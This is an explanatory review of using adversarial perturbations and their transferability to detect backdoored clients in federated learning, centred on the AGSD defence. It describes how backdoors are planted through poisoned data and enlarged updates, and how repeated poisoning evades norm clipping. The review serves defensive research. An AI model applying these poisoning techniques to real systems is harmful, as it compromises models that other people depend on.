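# Using adversarial transferability to detect backdoors in federated learning

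## Federated learning, backdoors and adversarial perturbations

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stays with its owners. Phones, hospitals or companies (the "clients") each train a copy of the model on their own records and send only the trained copy to a central server, which combines the copies into one model. Nobody at the server sees the training data, so a client can train on doctored examples and plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that makes the finished model give an answer the attacker chose whenever an input carries a particular mark.

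One proposed way to catch such clients exploits another weakness of neural networks, which is that small, calculated changes to an image can push them into error. The server makes such changes to a few images and runs every client's model on them, in the hope that backdoored models will classify them more uniformly and more confidently than clean ones. In *Adversarially Guided Stateful Defense Against Backdoor Attacks in Federated Deep Learning*, Ali, Nepal and colleagues (2024) tested the fullest published version, a defence called AGSD, on image classifiers.

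### One round of federated averaging

*Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore et al., 2016) proposed the standard procedure for federated learning with phones in mind. The photos and typed text on a phone could improve an image classifier or a keyboard, but the text can include passwords, and the owner has good reason not to upload either.

Training runs in rounds. The server holds the global model, a long list of numbers (its parameters) written $w_t$ at round $t$. It picks some clients at random and sends them $w_t$. Each selected client trains the model for a few passes over its own data, which gives a local model $w_{t,i}$, and returns either that model or its difference from $w_t$. This is the client update. The server then averages:

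$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \frac{1}{c}\sum_{i \in S_t}\left(w_{t,i} - w_t\right)$$

Here $S_t$ is the set of selected clients and $c$ is their number. A common simulation has 100 clients, ten of which take part in each round. McMahan's group weighted each client by the size of its dataset, whereas the formula above weights all clients equally. *BackFed* (Dao, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of attacks and defences, gives a security reason for preferring equal weights: a malicious client can lie about how much data it has.

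Averaging the parameters of separately trained models does not always work. When McMahan and colleagues averaged two digit recognisers that had started from different random parameters, the result performed badly. When both had started from the same parameters and then trained on different data, the average performed better than either model. Every round of federated averaging begins from a shared model, so the client models in a round are closely related. This may also help explain why a perturbation computed on one model tends to work on another.

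### Planting a backdoor

The basic technique predates its use in federated learning. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, took a standard network for reading handwritten digits and tampered with its training set. They copied some of the images, lit up a single pixel in the bottom right corner of each copy, and gave the copies a false label. Then they trained on originals and copies together. In symbols, the attacker picks a subset of examples and makes the replacement

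$$(x,\, y) \;\rightarrow\; (x + \tau,\; y_\tau)$$

where $\tau$ is the trigger and $y_\tau$ the target class. That corner is always dark in ordinary digit images, so the lit pixel predicts the false label perfectly, and training builds a detector for it into the network. The group could in fact see first-layer filters that responded to the trigger.

Clean images keep their correct labels, so training doesn't push the network to classify them differently. Across all 90 pairings of a true digit with a false one, the error on clean images rose by at most 0.17 percentage points over an honestly trained network, and in some cases it fell. The network failed to give triggered images the attacker's label at most 0.09% of the time. Such a model will therefore pass a check on ordinary validation images. Gu and colleagues also stuck a yellow Post-it note on a real stop sign, and their backdoored traffic-sign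 detector labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

Researchers describe such a model by its clean accuracy and its attack success rate. Suppose a test set has 1,000 images, 100 in each of ten classes, and the target class is "bird". If the model classifies 920 of the images correctly, including 90 of the birds, its clean accuracy is 92%. Researchers then add the trigger to the 900 images that do not show birds. If the model labels 810 of these as birds, its attack success rate is 90%. They exclude the real birds because labelling a bird "bird" is not evidence of an attack. If they included them, a model with no backdoor that recognised 90 of the birds would have an attack success rate of at least 9%.

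The attacker wants both numbers high. *SoK* (Lian, Zeng and Wang, 2026), a review of backdoor attacks that several clients carry out together, defines the rate this way, over all test images outside the target class. Ali and colleagues count only images that the model classified correctly before the trigger was added (830 in the example), so figures from different papers are not always strictly comparable.

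### The attack in a federation

If a malicious client only poisons its own data, it supplies one of the ten updates being averaged, the other nine pull the model back, and the global model soon loses the backdoor. *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues, 2018) was the first to describe how an attacker can get around this. The server cannot check how a client produced the parameters it submits, so a malicious client can enlarge its update enough to offset the dilution, which brings the average close to the backdoored model. This works best late in training, when the honest updates have become small and largely cancel out.

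Their main image experiment used CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, with 100 clients, ten of which took part in each round. The attacker wanted the model to classify cars with some unusual feature, such as racing stripes, as birds. A single malicious submission raised the model's accuracy on this backdoor task to almost 100% without reducing its accuracy on the main task. The backdoor then faded gradually as honest training continued. Training on poisoned data without enlarging the submission did not introduce the backdoor in a single round.

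That result assumes a server that averages every update it receives, and it no longer describes the threat well. Dao and colleagues reran the enlarged one-round attack on CIFAR-10 with a fixed pixel pattern as the trigger. Its success rate was 99.4% under plain averaging and 0.0% under norm clipping, which caps the size of an update. But when 10% of the clients poisoned their data repeatedly over 300 rounds without enlarging their updates, the success rate reached 58.2% under plain averaging and 48.9% under clipping. The enlarged attack is easy to stop, but repeated poisoning produces updates of fairly ordinary size, and a useful detector has to recognise them.

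All of this assumes a threat model in which the attacker controls the data, training and submitted parameters of its own clients, and may change tactics from round to round, but controls neither the server nor anyone else's training. One attacker usually controls several clients. Lian and colleagues give the examples of compromised devices, fake identities and colluding organisations. Dao and colleagues assume that the attacker controls 10% of all clients, while Ali and colleagues typically assume 45%. The share matters a good deal, because at 45%, a server that picks ten clients at random from a hundred will draw a malicious majority in about a quarter of its rounds.

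The server is honest and can inspect each client's update separately, but it has no access to the data behind the update. Some real systems, however, use secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that hides individual updates from the server. Bagdasaryan and colleagues argued that under this protocol the server can neither detect a malicious update nor trace who sent it. There is less agreement on whether the server may have any clean images. AGSD needs a small held-out set, typically 50 images, whereas the threat model in *BackFed* excludes clean validation data for privacy reasons.

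### Perturbations computed after training

Neural networks also make strange mistakes when nobody has tampered with their training. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) studies inputs that a model misclassifies, often with high confidence, although they differ only slightly from inputs it classifies correctly. The slight difference is called an adversarial perturbation.

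Finding one takes the same calculus as training does. Training computes how the loss $J$, a measure of the model's error, changes with each parameter $\theta$, and adjusts the parameters to bring the loss down. One can just as well hold the parameters fixed and compute how the loss changes with each pixel of the input $x$, whose correct label is $y$. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) does this once and moves every pixel by the same small amount $\varepsilon$ in whichever direction raises the loss:

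$$x' = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\!\left(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\right)$$

Tiny changes to each pixel can have a large combined effect because an image has so many pixels. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers. If a linear model's weights have an average size of 0.1, shifting each number by 0.01 in the harmful direction moves the model's score by 0.01 × 0.1 × 3,072, or about 3.1, which can easily be enough to change the answer. Random noise of the same size has almost no effect because its contributions to the score mostly cancel.

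Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks behave linearly enough for the same sum to apply. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ on a preprocessed version of CIFAR-10, FGSM gave a convolutional network an error rate of 87.15%, and the network assigned its wrong answers an average probability of 96.6%. High confidence in a wrong answer therefore does not by itself indicate a backdoor, and a detector that uses confidence has to rely on backdoored models being *more* confident than clean ones.

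FGSM takes a single straight step, and the loss of a real network curves. As *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) notes, its designers built it for speed and never meant it to find the smallest change that works. The obvious refinement is to take several smaller steps, recompute the gradient after each, and keep the total change within $\varepsilon$. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, treat this as projected gradient descent (PGD):

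$$x^{k+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\!\left(x^{k} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\!\left(\nabla_x J(\theta, x^{k}, y)\right)\right)$$

The step size is $\alpha$. The set $\mathcal{S}$ contains the allowed perturbations, here those that change no pixel by more than $\varepsilon$, and $\Pi$ moves any result outside this set to the nearest allowed point. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several test images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They conjectured that no attack that relies on gradients alone will do much better than PGD. AGSD uses FGSM, which is weaker but needs only one gradient computation in total, whereas PGD needs one per step.

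Perturbations and triggers are easy to confuse because both are changes to an input that produce a wrong answer. The attacker chooses a trigger before or during training, and the poisoned training ties it to the target class, so the same trigger works on practically any image. A perturbation is computed after training, from the gradients of a finished model, for one particular image. Bagdasaryan and colleagues explain that a perturbation exploits the model's existing boundaries between classes, whereas a backdoor moves those boundaries.

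The distinction between backdoors and adversarial perturbations is not perfectly sharp. Some backdoor attacks optimise their trigger against the current global model, and Dao and colleagues found that one such trigger had a success rate of up to 60% on CIFAR-10 before the attacker had poisoned anything. It was in effect a single perturbation that worked on many images. This overlap gives a reason to think that perturbations might expose backdoors. If poisoning moves the boundaries between classes, an input pushed across the nearest boundary may end up in a different class in a poisoned model than in a clean one.

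### Uneven data and the detection problem

Honest clients also differ from one another, sometimes greatly. Data is IID (independent and identically distributed) when every example is drawn independently from the same distribution, but client data is rarely IID. McMahan and colleagues built an extreme case by sorting the digit images by label before dividing them among clients, so that most clients held only two digits. With one choice of training settings, the model needed 20 rounds to reach 99% accuracy when the images were shuffled before being divided, and 229 when they were sorted. Later simulations mostly use milder mixtures, drawn from a Dirichlet distribution whose parameter sets how uneven the clients' data is.

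In the sorted case, one client might have only 3s and 8s, and another only 1s and 7s. The first client never trains on other digits, so its model can raise the scores for 3 and 8 without increasing the training loss. After a few passes, it may well classify a 7 as a 3. Both clients are honest, yet their updates point in different directions, and each local model is biased towards a couple of classes. A backdoored model is also biased towards a class. Bagdasaryan and colleagues argued that because federated learning is meant to benefit from unusual data, the server should by design accept local models that are inaccurate and far from the global one.

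Only the attacker knows the trigger. If the server knew it too, it could easily detect a backdoor by adding the trigger to some images, running each client's model on them and counting how many are classified as the target class. The trigger might be one pixel, a sticker or the paint on a car, and the target might be any of the 43 classes in GTSRB, the traffic-sign dataset that Ali and colleagues mainly use. Clean accuracy doesn't reveal a backdoor, and the size of an update reveals only clumsy attacks. Siding with the majority of clients fails in any round where the attacker controls the majority. The server needs a symptom that a backdoored model shows even on images without the trigger, and that an honest client's model doesn't show even if it was trained only on 3s and 8s.

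## Why perturbations transfer between client models

AGSD looks for signs of a backdoor in how each client's model classifies perturbed images. The server first averages all the updates of the round, before rejecting any, into a provisional aggregate. It then computes one set of perturbations on this aggregate, rather than a new set for each client, and runs every client's model on the same perturbed images. The method depends on transferability, the tendency of a perturbation computed on one model to change the outputs of another. If perturbations did not transfer, the client models would classify the images much as usual, and the server could not use the results to detect backdoors.

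### Transfer as agreement between gradients

The model on which the server computes a perturbation is the source. Let $g_s$ be the gradient of the source's loss with respect to the pixels of an image, and $g_i$ the same gradient for the model of client $i$. FGSM gives the perturbation $r = \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(g_s)$. If $r$ is small enough, the loss of client $i$'s model rises by about

$$g_i \cdot r = \varepsilon \sum_j g_{i,j}\,\mathrm{sign}(g_{s,j})$$

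where $j$ runs over the pixels. On the source itself every term is positive or zero, and to this approximation no other perturbation within the same limit raises the source's loss by more. On the client's model, a pixel adds to the loss if the two gradients have the same sign there and subtracts from it if they don't.

For example, suppose an image has two pixels, $\varepsilon = 0.1$, and the source gradient is (0.8, −0.3), which gives $r$ = (0.1, −0.1). This perturbation raises the source's loss by 0.08 + 0.03 = 0.11. Model A has the gradient (0.7, −0.2), so its loss rises by 0.07 + 0.02 = 0.09. Model B has the gradient (−0.1, −0.5), so its loss rises by −0.01 + 0.05 = 0.04. A perturbation computed on B itself would be (−0.1, −0.1) and raise B's loss by 0.06. The transferred perturbation therefore has two-thirds of the effect of a direct attack on B, although the gradients of B and the source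 point in quite different directions. Their signs differ only at the first pixel, which has little effect on B's loss.

In a real image the agreement has to hold over thousands of numbers. In the earlier CIFAR-10 example, the small shifts added up to about 3.1 only because all of them pushed in the harmful direction. If the shifts have equal effects but only 60% have the right sign for the client's model, most of them cancel and the total is about 0.6. The total is zero if only half have the right sign.

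A perturbation can raise a model's loss without changing its answer. For example, a model that gives the correct class a probability of 90% has a loss of 0.105 (the negative natural logarithm of 0.9). Adding 0.11 to this loss lowers the probability to about 81%, so the model still chooses the correct class. The approximation also becomes less accurate as the perturbation grows, because the gradient changes along the way.

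Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, worked out this account in general form. They measured transfer by the loss that the target model reaches on the perturbed input. If the attacker limits the Euclidean length of the perturbation, the effect of a transferred perturbation, as a share of the effect of a direct attack, is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients:

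$$R = \frac{g_s \cdot g_i}{\lVert g_s\rVert\,\lVert g_i\rVert}$$

In the example, $R$ is 0.997 for model A and 0.16 for model B. For FGSM, which limits the change to each pixel instead of the perturbation's total length, the corresponding shares are 1 and 0.67. The cosine is a useful guide to how well an FGSM perturbation will transfer, but it can be quite inaccurate.

Alignment is only a relative measure, since the size of the target's gradient limits how much any small perturbation can change its loss. Demontis and colleagues found that transfer also depends on how much the source's loss at a given point would change if it were retrained on a different sample of the same data. When the loss varies a lot, a perturbation may exploit a dip or bump that exists only in that copy of the model. Complex models vary more, so they should make worse sources.

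Their experiments mostly agreed with this. One task was to tell handwritten 8s from 9s, with the source and target trained on separate sets of 5,900 images. They used several kinds of classifier, each in a simple and a complex version. Perturbations transferred better between models with better-aligned gradients. Perturbations from simple sources transferred better on average, even when those sources were trained on only a fifth of the images, and complex targets were easier to fool than simple targets of the same kind. A second task, detecting Android malware, gave similar results.

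These were two-class problems, and the neural networks for the digit task had only two hidden layers of 50 units each, so they are quite different from the image classifiers in federated simulations. Demontis and colleagues also warn that gradient size and loss variance are comparable only between models trained with the same learning algorithm. Honest clients use the algorithm the server prescribes, but a malicious client can train however it likes, so its model's unusually strong reaction to a perturbation could come from its training settings rather than a backdoor.

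### Why separately trained models agree

The algebra doesn't explain why two models that start from different random parameters should have similar gradients at all. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, proposed that they learn the same fragile patterns from the data. A feature, in their account, is any function $f$ that turns an input into a number. With two classes labelled +1 and −1, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label, that is, if $\mathbb{E}[y f(x)] \ge \rho$ for some $\rho > 0$. It is robustly useful if some correlation survives the worst permitted perturbation $\delta$:

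$$\mathbb{E}\left[\inf_{\delta} \, y f(x+\delta)\right] \ge \gamma > 0$$

A non-robust feature helps predict the label, but a small perturbation of the input can reverse its correlation with the label. Ordinary training favors any feature that predicts the label, so two models trained on similar data will probably learn similar non-robust features, and a perturbation that reverses those features will mislead both models.

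The evidence comes from an experiment by Ilyas and colleagues. They chose a random class for each training image, perturbed the image slightly so that a standard model would assign it to that class, and relabelled it accordingly. The resulting dataset looks mislabelled to a person, since a picture of a dog may be labelled "cat". The visible content has almost nothing to do with the labels, and only the perturbations connect the images to their labels. New models trained on this dataset nevertheless classified unperturbed test images well. The perturbations must therefore have contained patterns that also occur in natural images and help to classify them.

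This shows that such features exist and that models use them, but not that every adversarial perturbation works through them. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge this, citing perturbations that Nakkiran built without non-robust features. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls examples of this kind "adversarial bugs" and attributes them to blind spots in one set of weights. Such bugs should transfer poorly to a model trained from scratch. But the client models in a federated round all start from the same global model's weights, so they may well share its bugs. That would make transfer within a round easier than the account of Ilyas and colleagues alone suggests, though this is a guess.

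Later theory has mostly tried to bound transfer from above. Zimmer and Karame (2025), in *Tuning for Two Adversaries*, building on earlier work, consider the probability that two models $F$ and $G$ both classify an image correctly and that a perturbation computed on $F$ then fools both. For small Euclidean perturbations, this probability is at most

$$\sum_{k \in \{F,G\}} \frac{\xi_k}{m_k - \varepsilon B_k\left(1+\sqrt{(1+\bar S)/2}\right) - \bar\sigma_k \varepsilon^2}$$

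Here $\xi_k$ is the model's average loss on ordinary data, $m_k$ is the smallest loss it can have on a wrong label, $B_k$ is an upper bound on the size of its gradient, and $\bar\sigma_k$ is the greatest curvature of its loss. $\bar S$ is the highest cosine similarity between the two models' gradients at any data point. Raising $\bar S$ shrinks both denominators, so better-aligned gradients allow more transfer, which agrees with Demontis and colleagues.

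Zimmer and Karame also conclude that a target with a more sharply curved loss resists transfer better. The formula doesn't give this directly, because with everything else fixed, more curvature shrinks the denominator and makes the bound larger. Their conclusion requires gradient similarity to fall as curvature increases, which they support with measurements. In their experiments, a lower learning rate produced a less smooth model and increased robustness to transferred attacks by up to 64%. The effect also appeared when several nodes shared the training. A client's learning rate could therefore change how its model scores on a perturbation test.

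*Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability* (2025) derives a different bound, on the target model's risk. The bound depends on how well the perturbation works on the source models, how sharply their combined loss changes around the perturbed image, and how much the source and target models differ. That difference is presumably small within a federated round. The role of sharpness is still disputed. *RobustBlack* (2024) reviews the competing explanations and notes conflicting results on whether flatter adversarial examples transfer better. Gradient similarity has stronger support than the other explanations.

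### Client models within one round

The models that a server compares have much more in common than the models in most of this literature, because they all start the round from $w_t$. Let $\Delta_i$ be the update of client $i$. If the updates are small, the input gradient of client $i$'s model is approximately

$$g_i \approx g_t + M\Delta_i$$

where $g_t$ is the input gradient of the global model and the matrix $M$ describes how that gradient changes with the weights. The provisional aggregate changes the weights by the average update $\bar\Delta$, so its gradient is about $g_t + M\bar\Delta$. The difference between a client's gradient and the source's is then $M(\Delta_i - \bar\Delta)$, and the large shared part $g_t$ cancels out.

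Perturbations should transfer better between the client models of one round than between independently trained models. They should transfer best late in training, when honest updates are small, and less well when clients train for many local steps or hold very different data. Poisoned updates need not be unusually large, so the perturbations should transfer to backdoored models as well as clean ones. These predictions are inferred from the algebra, and the closest measurements come from somewhat different settings.

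*Rethinking the Transferable Adversarial Attacks and Robust Defense in Federated Learning* (Xiong, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) uses the shared starting point to derive a bound. In its setting, one client, the attacker, computes a perturbation on its own model and uses it against another client, the victim. Both train with FedProx, a variant of federated averaging that penalises a local model for moving away from the global one. The paper measures transfer as the gap between the two models' losses on the same perturbed image. If the loss is high on the attacker's model and the gap is small, the loss must also be high on the victim's model.

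They first assume that the loss cannot change faster than a constant $\iota$ times the change in weights, so the gap is at most $\iota$ times the distance between the two models' weights. That distance is zero at the start of a round. Each local training step can multiply the existing distance by at most a factor $b$, and can add a further amount that depends on the learning rate $\eta$, the size of the gradients and the difference between the clients' class mixes. After $m$ steps this gives

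$$\left|J_A(x') - J_V(x')\right| \;\le\; \iota\,\eta\,D \sum_{l=0}^{m-1} b^{\,l}\, G_{m-1-l}$$

where $D = \sum_c |p_A(c) - p_V(c)|$ adds up the differences between the two clients' class shares and $G_{m-1-l}$ is the largest gradient at the corresponding step. (The theorem as printed adds $D$ and the sum together. The derivation multiplies them, as here.) Two clients with the same class mix have $D = 0$. A client with equal numbers of 3s and 8s and another with equal numbers of 1s and 7s have $D = 2$, the largest possible value. When $b$ is greater than 1, the bound grows faster and faster with the number of local steps.

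The result makes the intuition about skewed data precise, but it accounts only for differences in class proportions. When $D = 0$, the bound implies that the two models are identical, which is true only if both clients' images of each class follow the same distribution and every training step uses the exact average gradient over that distribution. Two hospitals with the same proportion of each diagnosis but different scanners would violate the first condition. An attacker can also violate it by adding a trigger to its data while keeping the class proportions of an honest client, in which case the bound is the same for both clients.

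Xiong and colleagues then simulated 10 or 100 clients on CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. Attack success fell as the attacker's and victim's weights grew further apart. The loss gap widened as the two clients' class mixes diverged, with rank correlations above 0.4 and 0.5 on the two datasets. The correlations are moderate, so class mix is only part of the explanation.

Without a defence, the attacks reduced accuracy on the perturbed images to below 1% in every setting, including those with non-IID data. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that data skew protects the victim, because accuracy this low leaves almost no room for a difference between settings. The attacks took 100 steps with $\varepsilon = 8/255$. AGSD's single FGSM step should be considerably weaker, and differences between clients may affect it more.

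Kim, Madaan and colleagues (2022) measured transfer between clients in *Characterizing Internal Evasion Attacks in Federated Learning*. They divided CIFAR-10 unevenly among 40 clients, trained the clients in three ways, and had each client attack all the others with ten-step PGD. Under plain federated averaging, all clients end up with the same global model, so each client was in effect attacking its own model, and accuracy fell from 93% to 0%. When clients trained alone, accuracy fell only from 38% to 33%, because their models were so different that attacks hardly transferred. Under FedEM, a form of personalised federated learning in which each client mixes several shared models in its own proportions, accuracy fell from 76% to 13%.

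Gradient alignment between clients followed the same order. On a scale where 0 means perfect alignment and higher values mean less alignment, the average was 0 for federated averaging, 0.78 for FedEM and 1.31 for clients that trained alone. FedEM's partly shared models thus had partly aligned gradients, and most attacks still transferred between them.

In another experiment, which comes closer to a detection round, Kim and colleagues let each client continue training the finished global model on its own data, the same sequence as in a federated round. As local training went on, the client models diverged and attacks transferred less. However, this tuning came after federated training had ended, and the attacks came from individual clients. AGSD computes its perturbations on the average of all the clients' models, which should be closer to most of them than any single client's model is. Kim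 and colleagues also found that more attacks succeeded when they averaged the perturbations from several FedEM clients, which is some indirect evidence that combining sources helps.

### Substitute models against the final global model

Federated learning might also make transfer harder. *Towards Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Federated Learning* (Li, Gao and Wang, 2023) is the most detailed study of this. In its scenario, some clients behave honestly throughout training, then pool their data and train a substitute model on it. They use perturbations computed on the substitute to attack the final global model, whose weights they cannot access. The main simulation divided CIFAR-10 evenly and at random among 100 clients, ten of which took part in each round.

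The transfer rate is the percentage of perturbed images that fool the global model, among those that fool the substitute and whose originals both models classify correctly. Using AutoAttack, a combination of several strong attacks, attackers with the data of 3 of the 100 clients achieved a transfer rate above 80%. With ordinary ten-step PGD, they needed the data of 7 to 10 clients to reach 80%, and they also had to enlarge the dataset with altered copies of the images and start from a pretrained network. Without those two steps, the data of one or two clients gave a rate of about 3%.

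Li and colleagues also found that federated models resist transfer better than models trained centrally, with all the data in one place. To make the comparison fair, they stopped training both kinds of model at the same clean accuracy. The table gives the transfer rates they measured with PGD, in per cent. ResNet50 is a standard deep network for images, the CNN is a much smaller one, and ImageNet200 is a larger and harder set of photographs.

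| Network and data | Central source, central target | Central source, federated target | Federated source, federated target | Federated source, central target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, CIFAR-10 | 91.5 | 71.9 | 99.8 | 97.7 |
| CNN, CIFAR-10 | 68.2 | 56.6 | 76.3 | 71.8 |
| ResNet50, ImageNet200 | 83.1 | 54.0 | 95.6 | 86.7 |

Federated models resist perturbations from centrally trained sources. But when the source was also federated, transfer to a federated target was higher than for any other pairing, at 99.8% for ResNet50 on CIFAR-10. The attackers could exploit this by using their pooled data to simulate a small federation and train a substitute model. As they added more clients' data, the transfer rate of this substitute eventually rose to 99%, whereas that of a centrally trained substitute peaked and then declined. Dividing the data differently from the real federation made no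 significant difference.

Li and colleagues next asked which parts of federated training cause the resistance, using mainly centrally trained source models. Dividing the data among more clients lowered the transfer rate (rank correlation −0.63 for ResNet50 and −0.83 for the CNN). Averaging more clients in each round also lowered it (−0.71 to −0.83). The evidence on uneven data is more mixed. Transfer fell for both networks when each client held fewer classes. When the researchers varied the Dirichlet parameter, which is higher for more even data, transfer rose with the parameter for ResNet50 (0.59) but not for the CNN (0.07). Differences in the amount of data per client also had a significant effect only on ResNet50.

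The theoretical explanation is weaker than the experiments. It assumes models of a very simple quadratic form. It also compares lower bounds on transfer for federated and centrally trained targets, but a smaller lower bound for one does not show that less transfer occurs. According to a separate theorem, averaging $n$ models divides one part of the error on perturbed images by $n$. But the theorem is about averaging the models' outputs, while federated learning averages their parameters, and for deep networks the two give different results.

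These attackers have a fraction of the data and must train a substitute from other starting weights. A server that screens clients during training has the weights of every client model, and its source is the average of the models it wants to test. The table entry closest to this situation has a federated source and a federated target, but it probably understates the similarity between the server's source and the client models, because its two models came from separate training runs. The protective effect of averaging applies to a global model that has just been averaged, whereas the server tests client models straight after local training, before it has settled on a new global model.

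A perturbation that fools every model is ideal for an attacker, but it could be useless to a server that only counts errors. At a transfer rate near 100%, honest and malicious clients would make about the same number of errors, so any usable difference would have to be in which wrong class each model predicts or how confident it is. A model that stays correct is no easier to interpret, because its client might hold very uneven data, have trained for longer than the others, or have used a low learning rate to make the model harder to fool.

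## Experiments on single models: how a backdoor changes the response to perturbations

AGSD relies on the hypothesis that backdoored and clean models make different mistakes on the same perturbed images. A backdoored model should assign these images to the target class more often than a clean model (adversarial bias) and be more confident when it errs (adversarial overconfidence). Most of the evidence comes from single models trained outside any federation.

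### Why a perturbation might find the backdoor

A successful trigger moves almost any image into the target class, so the distance from such an image to that class is at most the length of the trigger. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Practical Detection of Trojan Neural Networks*, call this a shortcut ("Trojan" is another word for a backdoor). If the shortcut is shorter than the path to any other wrong class, a perturbation chosen only to raise the loss will often move the image into the target class. The backdoor would also explain the high confidence. Every training image with the trigger carried the target label, so the network learned to treat the pattern as near-certain evidence for that class.

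The geometric argument is not conclusive, though. Suppose the trigger is a white square of 3 × 3 pixels in a black corner of a CIFAR-10 image. It changes 27 color values from 0 to 1, so its Euclidean length is √27, or about 5.2. An FGSM perturbation with $\varepsilon = 8/255$ changes all 3,072 values by about 0.03 each and has a length of only 1.7. This perturbation cannot reproduce the square, so the hypothesis holds only if the network also responds to faint or scattered traces of it.

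There is some evidence that backdoored networks also respond to variants of their triggers. Wang and colleagues altered photographs, and even random noise, to maximise the activity of neurons in backdoored networks. The shape of the trigger appeared in the altered images, sometimes in a different colour or place. They suspect that convolution, which applies the same filters all over an image, widens the range of patterns that work as triggers.

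The model's confidence also depends on the size of the perturbation. If a perturbation moves an image just across a decision boundary, the model assigns nearly equal probabilities to the classes on either side. A larger perturbation can move the image further into the target class's region and make the model more confident in that class.

### AGSD's preliminary experiments

Ali and colleagues perturbed 500 random traffic-sign images from GTSRB with FGSM. They ran clean and backdoored versions of ResNet-18, a standard image network, on these images after different numbers of passes through the training data. The backdoored models' predicted classes had a lower standard deviation and higher confidence than those of the clean models. Both differences grew with the strength of the backdoor attack.

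Ali and colleagues then replaced the traffic signs with 500 images from CIFAR-10, a dataset of animals and vehicles. The pattern held even though none of these images belonged to a class the models had learned. They conjecture that both symptoms come from the backdoor and do not depend on the distribution of the training data. If so, a server could run the test with almost any public images.

These experiments provide some evidence, but not much. The paper graphs the results without giving the values, and it does not specify which model the group used to compute the traffic-sign perturbations. If they attacked each model directly, the experiment does not test whether perturbations transfer between models.

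The two symptoms may also overlap. The paper's formula for confidence averages the probabilities that the model $f$ gives each class $k$ over all $N$ perturbed images $x'_j$, and only then takes the largest:

$$\max_k \; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} f_k(x'_j)$$

A model that classifies one perturbed image as a stop sign and another as a speed limit, each with a probability of 99%, has a confidence of only about 50% by this formula. A model that classifies both as stop signs with a probability of 80% has a confidence of 80%. The measure therefore rises when predictions become more uniform, even if each one has a lower probability. If the graphs were computed with this formula, adversarial overconfidence partly measures adversarial bias again.

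### Which class the perturbed images reach

*Progressive Backdoor Erasing via connecting Backdoor and Adversarial Attacks* (Mu, Niu and colleagues, 2022) provides better evidence for adversarial bias. Mu, Niu and colleagues backdoored classifiers for CIFAR-10, GTSRB and the 200-class Tiny-ImageNet by poisoning 10% of the training images. They used five backdoor attacks, ranging from a fixed patch to WaNet, which slightly warps the whole image. They then ran adversarial attacks directly on each model, without aiming at any class.

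A clean model assigned 10,000 perturbed CIFAR-10 images about evenly to the nine wrong classes, with roughly 11% in each. Models backdoored with WaNet assigned more than 40% to the target class, whichever of the ten classes the attacker had chosen. Other triggers and datasets gave a similar pattern. The bias is large, but more than half of the images can still fall in other classes.

The perturbed images also resembled triggered ones inside the network. Mu and colleagues compared the outputs of the last convolutional layer and found that the distance between perturbed and triggered images was much smaller after the model was backdoored. It fell from 48.1 to 15.9 for WaNet and from 124.2 to 75.1 for a trigger blended into the whole image. The smallest reported fall was from 40.4 to 28.7, for an attack that generates a different trigger for each input. So perturbed images seem to reach the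 target class through some of the same neurons that the trigger activates.

For a linear classifier, the group proved that part of the perturbation $r$ must point along the trigger. If the classifier separates the clean training images by a very wide margin, their bound approaches

$$\frac{|r_P|}{|r|} \;\ge\; \frac{\sqrt2-1}{\sqrt{(\sqrt2-1)^2+1}} \approx 0.38$$

where $r_P$ is the component of $r$ in the direction of the trigger. Mu and colleagues conclude that the perturbation is "very similar" to the trigger, which overstates the result. A ratio of 0.38 allows an angle of 67.5 degrees between them. It is still far more than chance, since a random direction among 3,072 dimensions would typically have a ratio of about 0.02. The theorem also covers only triggers that add a fixed pattern, so it doesn't explain the result for WaNet.

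Their defence is closer to a causal test. If perturbed images act like triggered ones, training a backdoored model on perturbed images with correct labels should weaken the backdoor. On CIFAR-10, doing this and then training further on clean images reduced attack success rates from 99–100% to between 0.5% and 1.4%. Training on clean images alone left them between 4% and 13%. *Towards Unified Robustness Against Both Backdoor and Adversarial Attacks* (2024) describes an earlier use of the same connection, in which other researchers deliberately planted a "trapdoor" in a model so that adversarial examples would resemble it and become easy to detect.

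Mu and colleagues chose different perturbation settings for each backdoor attack, which favours the hypothesis. A server has to use the same settings every time, because it has no information about which attack, if any, it faces.

### Detectors that look for the shortcut

Several methods test a finished model for a backdoor by searching for the shortcut directly. The best known is Neural Cleanse (2019). For each class, it looks for the smallest patch that makes the model assign images of all other classes to that class. If one class needs a much smaller patch than the rest, the method reports that class as the target of a backdoor. The patch is an estimate of the trigger, and estimating the trigger this way is called trigger inversion.

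Wang and colleagues thought patch size was too crude a measure, so their TrojanNet Detector compares two kinds of perturbation. For each class, it computes one universal patch that changes the model's predictions on images from all the other classes. It also computes a separate patch for each image that makes the model assign the image to that class. If the class is the target of a backdoor, both kinds of patch should use the shortcut and activate the same neurons. The detector measures this overlap with the cosine similarity of the activations just before the final classification. The similarities clustered near 1 for the target class of a backdoored model, but were scattered around 0 for other classes and for clean models.

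The group tested 85 backdoored and 85 clean models of three architectures, trained on CIFAR-10, GTSRB and a nine-class version of ImageNet. Given two to five clean images per class, the detector recognised 82 of the backdoored models and 84 of the clean ones, while Neural Cleanse recognised 48 and 54, respectively. The detector used a similarity threshold of 0.7, and its results depend somewhat on that choice. For thresholds from 0.54 to about 0.9, the group reports only that the detection rates stay above 76.5% for backdoored models and 82% for clean ones.

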